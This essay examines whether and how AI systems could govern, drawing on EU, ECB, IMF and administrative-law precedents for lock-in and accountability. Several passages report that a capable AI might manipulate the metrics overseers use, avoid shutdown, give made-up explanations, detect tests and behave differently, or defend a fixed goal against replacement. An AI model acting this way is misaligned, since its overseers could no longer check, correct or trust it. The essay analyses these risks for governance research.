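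The third objection is that computers lack morality and so should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing. Sætra points out that, taken literally, this would forbid even brake assistance in cars. Power also cannot corrupt the morals of a machine that has none. Sætra thinks the real concern is who is accountable for the machine's decisions, which the fifth objection covers.

Fourth, citizens cannot follow the system's reasoning. Sætra responds that politicians don't understand everything their experts do either, and that results can justify a decision. The philosopher John Danaher had already rejected that kind of answer, arguing that an existing problem does not excuse a worse version of it. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* takes the middle position that secrecy makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. For example, a family that loses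 a benefit may have a right to reasons it can challenge, and a good average result would not satisfy that right.

The last objection is that it would be unclear who is accountable. Sætra suggests holding the producers legally responsible or setting up a human council to oversee the system. The council would need members who understand the system well enough to control it, and Sætra admits that few people do.

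Sætra's conclusion holds only if people keep control over society's values, watch for bias, and can step in or scale the system back. The pandemic had just shown why these conditions matter, since many models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly when behaviour changed. Companies that build such systems also want profits, so they need supervision that a box of unknown origin would not.

Sætra has since stressed the risks more. Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra* advises being wary of going "all out" on technocracy. According to the University of Oslo, Sætra argues that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it.

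### Who measures the results?

Sætra's box comes with its superiority already established. Rost asks how anyone could establish it for a system far more capable than its overseers.

Rost considers the appeal to results the strongest case for AI government, and accepts that it works for central banks and public health authorities. But a far more capable system is harder to judge by its results, because its decisions may change society so much that overseers cannot tell what would have happened without it. It can also predict which figures overseers will look at and influence them.

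Overseers could look for better measures, but then somebody has to decide whether the new ones capture what people care about. The system may understand that better than anyone else. This produces a regress: legitimacy requires independent evaluation, evaluation requires good measures, and checking the measures requires the abilities that the overseers lack. (Rost also argues that several separate checks on the system would fail together for this reason.)

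For example, a health ministry might tell an AI system to shorten hospital waiting lists. If the system does this by making it harder for family doctors to refer patients, the doctors will notice, and the ministry can start counting refused referrals as well. Such corrections stop working if the harm is so subtle or slow that only the system can detect it.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that no human could understand from reasoning that is kept secret. COMPAS was hard to examine because its developer claimed trade secrets, but people could have understood its calculations. Research tools may reveal reasoning hidden inside an AI model, but they would not help if that reasoning were beyond any human's understanding.

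One could object that Rost's argument assumes its conclusion, because democratic standards of public reasoning will naturally exclude a ruler whom nobody can understand. Rost replies that the same standards yield mixed results for existing institutions, so they do not rule out everything. The objection applies least to the regress, because the regress is also a problem for people who care only about outcomes. But the regress assumes that judging the work takes about as much ability as doing it, which is true only of some problems.

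### Work that others can check

In mathematics, checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. AI models can now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A mathematician who could never have found such a proof can still be sure it is correct, as long as it proves the intended statement.

Researchers can also check simulated diagnosis, because they know the answer in advance. They can give an AI system and a group of physicians the same past cases, let both ask questions and order tests, and count how often each names the right disease. They don't need to be better diagnosticians than the system to do this.

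Much of the work of government cannot be checked against a known correct answer. If a minister asks an AI system whether to merge two agencies, somebody has to judge whether its report covers the points that matter and whether it leaves out a better option, and experienced officials may disagree about both.

A high score on problems with known answers is weak evidence that a system does such work well. Language models also tend to favour their own output when they grade it, so asking an AI system to assess its own advice would be a poor way to resolve Rost's regress.

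AI expertise is therefore easiest to trust where other people can verify it. People can check a national budget's revenue forecast against next year's tax receipts, but no later event will reveal the correct split between schools and pensions. Rost similarly suggests confining a very capable system to areas where people can judge it by outcomes.

### What people accept

Surveys cannot settle who has a right to rule, because people may reject a legitimate authority or welcome an illegitimate one. But they can show which arrangements a government would struggle to defend. The main experiments all predate the AI models of late 2026, so they are best read as a record of earlier attitudes.

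In April 2019, researchers asked 572 members of a German online panel about the EU's annual budget. The panel was not representative of the population, and 59% of participants had higher education. Each participant read one of three accounts, in which EU politicians decided alone, an AI system decided alone, or politicians passed a budget that an AI system had suggested. All three accounts gave the same division of the money. The table shows differences from the politicians-only version on five-point scales.

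| What participants rated | AI suggests, politicians decide | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence (input) | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Fairness of the process (throughput) | No clear difference | −0.35 |
| Likelihood of reaching the goals (output) | No clear difference | −0.22 |
| Acceptance of the decision (output) | No clear difference | −0.35 |

The researchers expected participants to rate AI higher than politicians on output, but participants rated it lower there too when it decided alone. When AI was involved but politicians made the final decision, only the rating for citizens' influence fell. Politicians alone already scored poorly on that measure, at 1.90 out of 5, so participants did not think AI would repair the EU's democratic deficit.

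*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) found more support for decisions by algorithm when people's own money was at stake. Its 212 participants, 98% of them students, earned tokens through luck, effort and talent. Pairs then chose whether another person or an algorithm should redistribute these earnings. About 64% of choices went to the algorithm. The share hardly changed when the human decision-maker had a possible reason to favour one side, so fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference.

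After seeing the outcomes, however, participants rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers accounted for what had been decided. Inconsistency had a much larger effect. Decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness were rated almost 1.4 points lower, whoever made them. Such decisions made up 13% of the algorithm's total and 3% of the human total. The algorithm was crude, drawing its decisions at random in proportion to the answers in an earlier survey. A current model might be more consistent, but the experiment cannot show whether people would rate its decisions as highly as a person's.

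People can also trust a government more while feeling that they have less control over it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. When the text described AI doing routine work and stressed the benefits, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. The feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 on a seven-point scale, by 0.36 points.

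Other participants read about the same benefits and one of three risks: the state would come to depend on AI, people could not properly challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them. Perceived loss of control then rose to about 5.4, and trust in AI fell below trust in human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Because the texts spelled out the risks, these responses show how people react to a warning and may be stronger than what they would feel in daily life.

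Being subject to an algorithm's decisions may not by itself change people's views on AI in public policy. In February 2023, researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and 1,502 completed the final survey. The researchers told each worker that either an algorithm or a member of staff had selected them for a better-paid task or turned them down. Workers who were told the algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put in less effort. Yet several days later, their views on AI in public policy were no different from those of the other workers, even if the algorithm had turned them down.

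The comments workers read during the task had more effect. Some workers rated experts' comments about AI, while others rated comments about fashion. Reading mostly positive comments about AI made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and reading mostly negative ones made them 8 points less likely. Workers who were initially sceptical also became more favourable after reading the positive comments. The comments made little difference to support for using AI in parole decisions, which was among the lowest to begin with.

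## Rules that are hard to change, and the ways out of them

The legal rules that give an expert body its power change much more slowly than views on AI, which can shift after a few comments. Lock-in means that a rule or arrangement persists because it is very hard to change, even when most people affected want change. Some lock-in is deliberate, since a promise is more credible when it is hard to break. But the same obstacles to change also protect rules that have turned out badly.

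### How a rule outlives its support

Changing the ECB's treaty mandate requires the consent of all 27 EU governments. If each government independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of unanimity falls to about 6%, even though about 24 governments would agree on average.

| Governments that must all agree | Each agrees with probability 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
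|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the European Community's founders) | 94% | 74% | 53% |
| 12 (the Community in 1988) | 89% | 54% | 28% |
| 27 (the EU today) | 76% | 25% | 6% |
| 160 (roughly the WTO) | 20% | 0.03% | Almost zero |

If two-thirds of the 27 governments were enough, a proposal that each supports with probability 0.90 would pass more than 99.9% of the time.

In reality, governments don't decide independently. Suppose half of all proposals are popular and half are divisive, and each government agrees to a popular one with a probability of 0.99 and a divisive one with a probability of 0.81. The average is still 0.90, but the chance of unanimity rises from 6% to 38% because the refusals are concentrated on the divisive proposals. Governments can also bargain. Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty in June 2008 and approved it in October 2009, after the other governments offered Ireland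 guarantees on matters such as tax and neutrality. But bargaining can also make agreement harder, since a government whose consent is required has a reason to hold out for concessions.

The WTO normally decides by consensus, which means that no member government at the meeting formally objects. A country with no stake in a proposal can therefore consent by staying silent. Members agreed on limits to fishing subsidies in 2022, but they never completed the much broader trade talks they began in Doha in 2001.

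These figures show why new agreements are rare, and *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988) explains why old ones survive. If governments fail to reach a first agreement, each remains free to act alone, but if they fail to agree on changes to an existing joint policy, that policy stays in place. Under unanimity, it stays for as long as a single member prefers it, however much circumstances have changed. The members may also have given up the right to act on their own, so they cannot replace the policy at home either.

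Scharpf's main European example was the Community's farm policy, which kept food prices far above world levels. Farmers produced huge surpluses, and consumers paid both higher prices in the shops and taxes to cover storing and selling the excess. West Germany paid more into the budget than it received, but it had itself insisted on high prices to protect its farmers' incomes. When it discovered how much the policy cost, reform was very difficult because it required unanimous agreement.

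Scharpf thought governments could reach agreement if they treated such a policy as a shared problem rather than bargaining for their own advantage. In 1992 farm ministers did agree to cut support prices for grain by roughly 30% and to compensate farmers with direct payments.

Standards that governments copy into national law persist for a different reason. If the Basel Committee dropped a standard, the standard would remain law in each country that had adopted it until that country's legislature or regulator repealed it. A country could repeal it alone, but foreign investors might then consider its banks less safe. The Committee's 1988 agreement set minimum total capital at 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, and that basic minimum still applies, although the Committee has added further requirements.

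Critics object that this puts too much policy beyond the reach of elections. Chatham House cites the legal scholar Dieter Grimm, who showed that EU law gives constitutional status to rules that a nation state would normally leave to ordinary legislation. Because these rules are in EU treaties, a new parliamentary majority cannot change them as it could an ordinary law.

### Reinterpreting the rule

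Officials can sometimes change what a rule means in practice without changing its text. The EU treaties forbid the ECB to finance governments. In 2012, soon after Mario Draghi promised to preserve the euro, the bank announced a programme called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). Under the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), it would buy government bonds from investors, not from governments, and only if the country concerned accepted strict conditions. The bank classed this as monetary policy, arguing that its interest-rate decisions were not having their proper effect across the euro area.

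Peter Gauweiler, a German member of parliament, and other complainants argued in Germany's constitutional court that the programme went beyond the bank's mandate. The German judges referred the question to the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled in June 2015 that the programme was lawful as long as the bank observed certain safeguards, according to *Gauweiler and the Outright Monetary Transactions Programme* (2015). The ECB had still not bought any bonds under the programme, Agence Europe reported in *Court of Justice of EU rules OMT programme compatible with treaties* (2015). The announcement had nevertheless helped to calm investors, and no parliament had to ratify anything.

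In *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016), the German Federal Constitutional Court accepted the ruling but had serious objections. It said the European judges had taken the bank's account of its own aims at face value, and it thought a bank so far removed from voters needed especially strict review. It allowed the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to take part only on six conditions. For example, the volume of purchases had to be limited from the outset, and some time had to pass between the issue of a government bond and its purchase.

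Four years later the same court went further over another programme, under which the euro area's central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds. In *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court found that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the programme's side effects, such as losses for savers. The Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the ECB justified the programme within three months. The ECB supplied documents explaining its reasoning, the German parliament accepted them, and the Bundesbank stayed in the programme.

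Reinterpretation made the rule more flexible but gave voters little extra influence. Chatham House considered it a problem for democracy that an unelected court and central bank were largely deciding a policy that so strongly affected who gains and who loses.

### Breaking the rule openly

Governments can also break a rule and rely on one another not to punish them. EU countries are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits within 3% of national income. Under the procedure that applied in 2003, the European Commission recommended each step against a country that exceeded the limit, and the Council, made up of national ministers, voted on it. The last step for a euro country could be a compulsory deposit that earned no interest and turned into a fine after two years. Germany had been the main promoter of these rules, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth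 Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005).

By November 2003 France and Germany had gone through most of the procedure, and the Commission asked ministers to take the last step before sanctions. This needed a two-thirds majority of the euro countries, excluding the one concerned. Dutzler and Hable explain that the vote failed mainly because the accused governments and others that expected to break the limit in future supported each other. Ministers instead suspended the procedure and gave both countries until 2005 to comply. They also asked for smaller cuts than the Commission had wanted: 0.8% of national income instead of 1% in France, and 0.6% instead of 0.8% in Germany.

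The Commission sued in the European Court of Justice. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the ministers' suspension because it departed from the procedure's rules. But the court could not annul the failed vote, since without a majority there was no decision to annul. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word".

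The breach helped bring about the reform that France and Germany needed. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2006), describes the vote as the climax of a debate that led governments to redesign the rules in 2005. The ECB (2005) found that the new rules allowed more flexibility and discretion in the procedure against countries with excessive deficits.

Enforcement is still uneven. Eleven EU countries had deficits of 3% or more in 2025, including France at 5.1% (Eurostat, *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP*, 2026). In November 2026 the Commission suspended the excessive deficit procedure for eight of the ten countries under it (ACTMedia, *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case*, 2026). France and Belgium had not yet passed budgets for the following year and also had an exemption for some defence spending (B.T., *Frankrig og Belgien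 undgår igen EU-krav trods store underskud og gæld*, 2026).

The Commission still seeks sanctions, however, and on the same day it recommended a fine for Bulgaria, according to Mediapool's *ЕК предлага глоба за България заради несправяне със свръхдефицита* (2026) ("Commission proposes fine for Bulgaria"). Large countries may find it easier to break the rules, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because the eight suspensions also covered Slovakia and Finland.

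### Leaving

A government that can neither change a rule nor safely break it may be able to leave the organization. Article 50 of the EU's main treaty lets a member state give notice of withdrawal without anyone's permission. Its membership ends after two years unless the two sides agree on another date or the other members unanimously grant more time. This reverses the default that Scharpf described, because the country leaves if talks deadlock, instead of staying bound.

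British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016, by 52% to 48%, and the United Kingdom left in January 2020. Parliament had first copied most EU rules into British law to avoid sudden legal gaps, so many stayed in force after the exit, though Parliament could now repeal them on its own. British firms that export to the EU must still meet its product standards, which British ministers no longer vote on.

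A country can win concessions just by threatening to leave. Scharpf notes that the French president Charles de Gaulle and the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher both won significant policy changes this way. The threat is much weaker when everyone knows the country would lose heavily by leaving.

Countries that borrow from the IMF can escape its loan conditions by repaying early. Argentina paid off its entire debt to the Fund, nearly $10 billion, in January 2006. It could afford to because several years of strong exports had rebuilt its reserves. But in 2018, after investors lost confidence in its currency, it returned to the IMF for the largest loan in the Fund's history. A government in crisis rarely has the money to repay, so early repayment offers little help when the conditions are hardest to bear.

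### Who carries out the decision

Reinterpretation, breach and exit all work because national governments and their staff carry out supranational decisions and can refuse. The German judges had no power to annul an ECB decision, but they could tell the Bundesbank's staff to stop buying bonds. The Commission could not send its own officials to Paris to cut spending, because French ministers and civil servants controlled the budget. When the United Kingdom left, British judges and customs officers followed their own parliament. Scharpf wrote in 1988 that the Community "must rely entirely upon member governments to execute its policies".

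Refusing helps only if the people who refuse control something essential. Greek officials could refuse to cut pensions, but they could not create euros, so when the ECB stopped increasing emergency credit to Greek banks in June 2015, the government had to close the banks for three weeks.

An AI system that makes binding decisions may likewise depend on people to carry them out. If it sets import duties and customs officers collect them, a minister who rejects a new duty can tell the officers not to charge it. The minister loses that option if the system also runs the ports' software and releases containers only after payment, and would then need someone with the access and skill to override the software. Whether the precedent applies therefore depends on who carries out the decisions as well as who makes them.

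### Three kinds of AI lock-in

AI systems can produce lock-in through fixed objectives, lost human skill or dependence on a supplier, and each requires a different remedy.

| Kind of lock-in | Why the arrangement persists | What a government needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed objectives | Nobody can change the system's goals, or nobody has permission to | Legal authority and technical access |
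| Lost human skill | Too few people can still do or check the work | Years of training and practice |
| Dependence on a supplier | One company controls the model or the software around it | A tested alternative and usable copies of its own records |

A welfare office might adopt a system designed mainly to prevent fraud. Ten years later, voters may care more about people whose claims the system wrongly refuses. If a treaty or contract protects the original goal, the office will keep putting fraud prevention first. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, worries about the same problem on a larger scale, with systems in 2050 still applying the values of 2026.

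Skill can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it. If the office has 100 experienced assessors, stops hiring, and loses 8% of those who remain each year, it will have 43 after ten years. The loss may begin before the software arrives, because people have little reason to train for work they expect a machine to take over. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity declines past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. Those figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real institutions, so they illustrate the argument but add little evidence for it.

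A government can become dependent on a supplier even if it may legally change the system whenever it likes. The supplier might raise its price, withdraw a model or refuse a modification. Having several suppliers, like the 17 partners on the UAE's platform, helps only if one of them could take over another's work. The dependence gets worse when a ministry loses its own experts, because it will then find it hard to judge a rival's offer.

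### A rule that enforces itself

Fixed objectives could last far longer than any treaty if AI systems defended them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for millions of years. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

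Such an institution would have to preserve the meaning of its rule. Nobody can ask the people who drafted a treaty in 1957 how it applies to something they never imagined, but an AI system that had learned their intentions in detail could answer. Engineers could keep identical copies of the system in many places and use error correction, which detects and repairs damaged data, to stop the copies from degrading.

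The institution would also have to keep acting on that meaning, even though AI systems that learn from experience might gradually acquire different goals. To guard against this, it could often restart them from a tested state and have several copies decide the same case by majority vote. For hard cases, it could have a fresh copy of the original system rule.

Finally, the institution would need to survive opposition. Finnveden et al. assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. Many past regimes fell because soldiers or police joined a coup or allowed it to happen, which AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not do.

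If such an institution enforced a trade treaty, governments would lose the usual ways of escaping its rules. A fresh copy of the original system would reject any new interpretation of the text. Governments could not tell customs officers to ignore violations, because there would be no customs officers. They could leave the treaty only if the institution's goals permitted it or if they were strong enough to defeat the institution.

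The paper claims that this is possible, not that it is likely. It expresses fair confidence that values can be stored and that an already dominant institution can be defended, but less confidence that developers can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals stable. It also describes possible benefits, since people could design an institution to resist every source of change except those they endorse, such as democratic votes.

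No ministry's AI system today comes close to meeting these conditions, so the claim about millions of years has little bearing on current programmes. Automating the jobs of people who could refuse an order is more relevant, because it can happen one office at a time.

### What states need from their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this piecemeal replacement could be dangerous even if no AI system ever seizes power. States respond to citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve in the army and police. Even a dictator needs police officers who follow orders, and officers sometimes refuse. If AI systems did most of this work and generated most tax revenue, governments would have less reason to care what citizens want. Elections might continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems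 to draft laws and explain what the laws mean.

Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live largely on oil revenue as evidence. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups, so they depend less on everyone else. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and remained a democracy. Its elections and courts were well established before it found oil, so strong institutions may survive a fall in the state's dependence on its citizens, though countries with weaker institutions would have less protection.

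One could also object that voters can have power without being useful, because they could elect a government that limits automation or taxes AI companies and shares out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition between states would push governments to automate anyway, and that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to influence politics. The disagreement is largely about whether votes still have force when citizens can no longer back them up by withholding work, taxes or obedience. No state has run without its citizens' labour, so there is little direct historical evidence.

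The ECB and the Commission have always needed national officials, so their experience shows how governments escape rules that people enforce, but we can learn very little from it about rules that need no human enforcement.

### Replacing software and amending treaties

The obvious reply to these worries is that developers can retrain or replace software faster than governments can amend a treaty. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that developers can update AI systems much faster than people can learn new skills.

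This is a good reply for a system that one government fully controls. If parliament tells the welfare office to worry less about fraud and more about wrongful refusals, engineers can adjust the system and test it on past claims without having to persuade thousands of officials to change their habits. In this respect, an AI system may be easier to reform than a human bureaucracy.

Treaties are slow to change mainly because governments must consent. Someone could draft a change to the ECB's mandate in an afternoon, but all 27 EU countries would still have to approve it. If governments shared control of an AI system, their vetoes could also block its updates. Suppose they voted once every five years and each vote had a 25% chance of success. The average wait would be 20 years, so it would hardly matter whether the retraining afterwards took a month or a year.

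Retraining an AI system quickly also does little to make up for lost human skill. People still have to notice that the system is making bad decisions, specify what it should do instead and check that the new version does it. An office with too few experienced assessors could install new software within weeks and still not know whether claimants were better off.

If a government depends on an AI supplier, the supplier's next update could change how a welfare office treats thousands of claims overnight, without a vote. This is the opposite of lock-in, but people who wanted to keep the old rule would find it just as unwelcome. Being able to change software quickly helps the government only if it can choose when to make changes and has an alternative to the supplier.

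The reply fails altogether for the kind of institution that Finnveden and his co-authors describe, because that institution would stop engineers from replacing its software even if they knew exactly how to do it.

Governments can keep some of the ways out open if they are willing to fund them. Sahoo proposes protected budgets for human expertise and a requirement that people deliberate on the most important decisions, and accepts that both would be inefficient. An expiry date on the system's mandate would also help, because the mandate would lapse unless governments renewed it. The welfare office could have people decide a random tenth of its claims. That would keep about ten of the 100 assessors in practice and provide a regular comparison with the software's decisions. Ten people could not take over the whole office at short notice, but they could judge a replacement system and train new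 colleagues.

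## Holding an expert body to account

The welfare office's remaining assessors might notice that its software refuses too many valid claims. That helps only if someone can demand an explanation from the office and act if the explanation is poor. Expert bodies above the state have faced such demands for decades, mostly from people who know less about the subject.

### Disclosure, justification and consequences

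Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, gives "accountability" a narrower meaning than its common one, good government in general. His definition has three parts. A decision-maker has to disclose what it did. It has to justify its conduct to a particular audience, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, which can ask questions and pass judgement. It may also face consequences.

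The consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the decision-maker is only volunteering information. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone. One body can also judge while another imposes the consequences, as when auditors expose waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence, and it destroyed the public image and career of Édith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism.

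Under this definition, openness alone is not accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine what a government publishes. Consultation is not accountability either, because it happens before a decision and accountability comes afterwards. Publishing an AI system's code and inviting comments on it are useful, but they do not make a ministry answer to anyone for the system's decisions.

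Bovens distinguishes three purposes of accountability: democratic control, protection against abuse of power, and learning from mistakes. An arrangement can serve one purpose well and another badly.

### Reviewing the ECB, the IMF and the World Bank

The ECB's president answers questions from the European Parliament's economic committee, normally four times a year. The bank explains each rate decision at a press conference, and since 2015 it has also published an account of the discussion, about four weeks after the meeting. The accounts summarise the arguments without saying who made them or how anyone voted. The bank says national governors might otherwise come under pressure to favour their own countries. But it also means nobody in Parliament can ask a governor to defend a particular vote.

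The ECB's accountability is weakest on consequences. The European Parliament cannot dismiss board members or change the bank's mandate. Only the European Court of Justice can remove a board member early, and only if the bank's own Governing Council or Executive Board asks it to. The Parliament gives a non-binding opinion on appointments. In 2012 it voted against Yves Mersch, mainly in protest at an all-male board, and the European Council appointed him anyway. The Parliament's limited power is partly deliberate, since the bank's promise to control inflation relies on its independence.

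The IMF's Executive Board set up an internal review body, the Independent Evaluation Office, in 2001. The office reports to the Board and works independently of the managers and staff whose work it reviews. It cannot give orders, so its evaluations are mainly a tool for learning.

One evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined structural conditions, which require a borrower to carry out reforms such as privatising a bank. The IMF had decided in 2000 to use fewer of these, but the office reported in early 2008 that the number had hardly fallen. Programmes averaged about 17 structural conditions a year, and borrowers met only about half of them on time. In 2009 the IMF stopped requiring formal waivers when a country missed a structural reform. The evaluation probably contributed to this decision, but the financial crisis had also given the IMF a reason to make its loans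 more attractive. The number of structural conditions later rose again, so the change in conduct was limited.

The office had more trouble with disclosure when it reviewed the IMF's lending to Greece, Ireland and Portugal. It reported in 2016 that staff had prepared many documents outside the regular channels and that it could not find written records on some sensitive matters. In some cases it could not establish who had made a decision or what information they had at the time. Its evaluators had the expertise to judge the lending, but they could do little where records were missing.

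The World Bank lends to governments for development projects, and people affected by those projects can start a review themselves. Its Board created a three-member Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam on the Narmada river in India. Two or more people can complain that the Bank has harmed them, or is likely to, by breaking its own rules on matters such as resettlement. They need to know how the project would affect them, but they don't need technical expertise.

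The Panel's first case concerned Arun III, a planned dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995 after the Panel examined it. In 2000 the Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies in preparing a project to move about 58,000 farmers into a part of western China where Tibetans and Mongols lived. China then gave up the Bank's money and said it would pay for the project itself. The review ended the Bank's involvement, but local people could no longer use the Panel to object to the resettlement. The Panel has no power over governments and cannot award compensation.

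### Procedure as a substitute for knowledge

Overseers can often judge whether an expert body reached a decision properly, even when they cannot tell whether the decision is right. In 2020, for example, German judges found fault with the ECB's reasoning about its bond purchases without having to work out the best volume of purchases.

American courts have supervised expert agencies in this way for much longer. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws five lessons from that experience. The paper is mainly about using AI to govern AI, for example to propose the point at which a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities, but the legal principles come from ordinary government.

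A legislature can give experts real power and still keep them in check, but the right balance is hard to find. Legislators waste the expertise if they interfere too much, but an agency with too little oversight can pursue its own aims. American law is still adjusting this balance. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Caputo describes the decision as a judgement that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight.

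Another lesson is to limit an expert body's mandate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, although American courts have accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", so this rule has constrained agencies less than it might seem. Congress must also be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that people should likewise keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for themselves or supervise them closely. A government could enforce an AI system's mandate more strictly than an agency's by giving the system access only to the files and functions it needs for its task.

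The most relevant lesson for overseers who know less than the experts they oversee is to require reasons. In 1981 the American road safety agency scrapped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that many people would detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983 because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The judges could notice this omission without knowing how many lives airbags save.

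An agency's reasons must also be its true ones, and courts judge a decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census. Officials said they needed the answers to enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that they had wanted the question before they found this reason.

It is easier to get plausible reasons from an AI system than true ones. In 2023 researchers gave language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, yet their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and monitoring its reasoning could eventually offer better assurance than we have with human officials, whose minds nobody can inspect. That depends on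 how reliable the tools become. Until then, a court that accepted a model's explanation for a decision could be accepting one made up afterwards.

Public comment brings in knowledge that the experts lack. An American agency that proposes a rule must normally publish it, invite comments and respond to the important ones. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a food safety rule on smoked whitefish because the agency had not disclosed the research behind it or answered a producer's objection that the required heating would ruin the fish. Caputo wants AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and address public comments. Such systems could easily reply to 50,000 comments one by one, but a reply doesn't prove that the comment could have changed the outcome.

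Caputo's last lesson is that relying on others' competence is often sensible. Congress would have to become a very different institution to do the agencies' work itself, and that would make it worse at representing voters.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI raises. One difficulty is that procedural review is better at catching carelessness than well-documented mistakes. An agency can study all the evidence, answer every objection and still be wrong. A thorough written justification has been some evidence of careful work because people need time and thought to produce one. An AI system can write a 200-page justification for almost any decision in minutes, so judges would have less reason to treat it as a sign of care.

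### When the checks fail together

Rost argues that disclosure, justification and consequences protect the public partly because each can make up for weakness in the others. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning but still have to defend its record to a parliamentary committee, and politicians may be able to replace its leaders. These checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge for themselves whether the bank is doing its job.

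The ECB only partly fits this account. Its board members serve non-renewable terms, so nobody can threaten to deny them a second one. The bank therefore has to rely more on openness and explanation, which at least supports Rost's point that one check can compensate for another.

Rost expects these checks to break down if an AI system becomes far more capable than its overseers. They could read its records without understanding them and question it without being able to assess its answers. They might also be unable to tell when to switch it off, or to stop it from avoiding shutdown.

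Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the checks all rely on the same analysis and miss the bad decision whenever that analysis is wrong, all three miss it 30% of the time, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would not help.

Rost classifies the failure of accountability as mostly contingent, meaning that better tools for understanding AI systems might fix it, but adds that the tendency of the checks to fail together may be more fundamental. Checks on human institutions also fail together to some extent. When the IMF's evaluators could not find records of decisions about Greece, they had less to question people about and less basis for blaming anyone. The difference between human institutions and AI systems is one of degree, and it depends on whether overseers have evidence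 that the decision-maker does not control.

### Logs, reruns and changed inputs

Overseers of an AI system can require a full log of what went into each decision, including the documents the system consulted, the model version and its settings. No committee could give them equivalent evidence, because minutes leave out most of what members read and thought.

Overseers can also rerun an AI system's decision. Many AI systems have some randomness in their output, so a rerun may produce a different answer. If a system refuses a taxi licence in 190 of 200 reruns, the refusal reflects something stable about the application or the system, but if it refuses in 104 of 200, the outcome was close to chance. Committees may be just as arbitrary, but nobody can measure this by rerunning their decisions, because members remember what they decided and may want to defend it.

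The most useful test may be to change one input and leave everything else alone, which an inspector could do without understanding how the model works. The inspector could replace a Dutch name on the taxi application with a Moroccan one and run it another 200 times. A clear rise in refusals would be strong evidence that the name matters, whatever reasons the system gave.

This test can miss discrimination based on details other than the name. If people of Moroccan descent mostly live in a few districts, a system could treat them worse because of their postcodes, and changing the name would not affect the result. Inspectors would also have to vary postcodes and compare results across whole groups of applicants. They can't rerun the old model if the supplier deletes it, so a government would need the right to keep a working copy.

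These methods weaken Rost's argument mainly for work that other people can check. An AI system that recommends the same pension reform in all 200 reruns is consistent, but its recommendation may still be wrong.

A system may also behave differently in use than in tests. Test cases are often tidier than real ones, and developers may adjust a system until it does well on the test without improving it elsewhere. Once the system is in use, people learn what it rewards and change their applications to suit it. The system might also detect the test. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and to run cleanly only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI system might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to.

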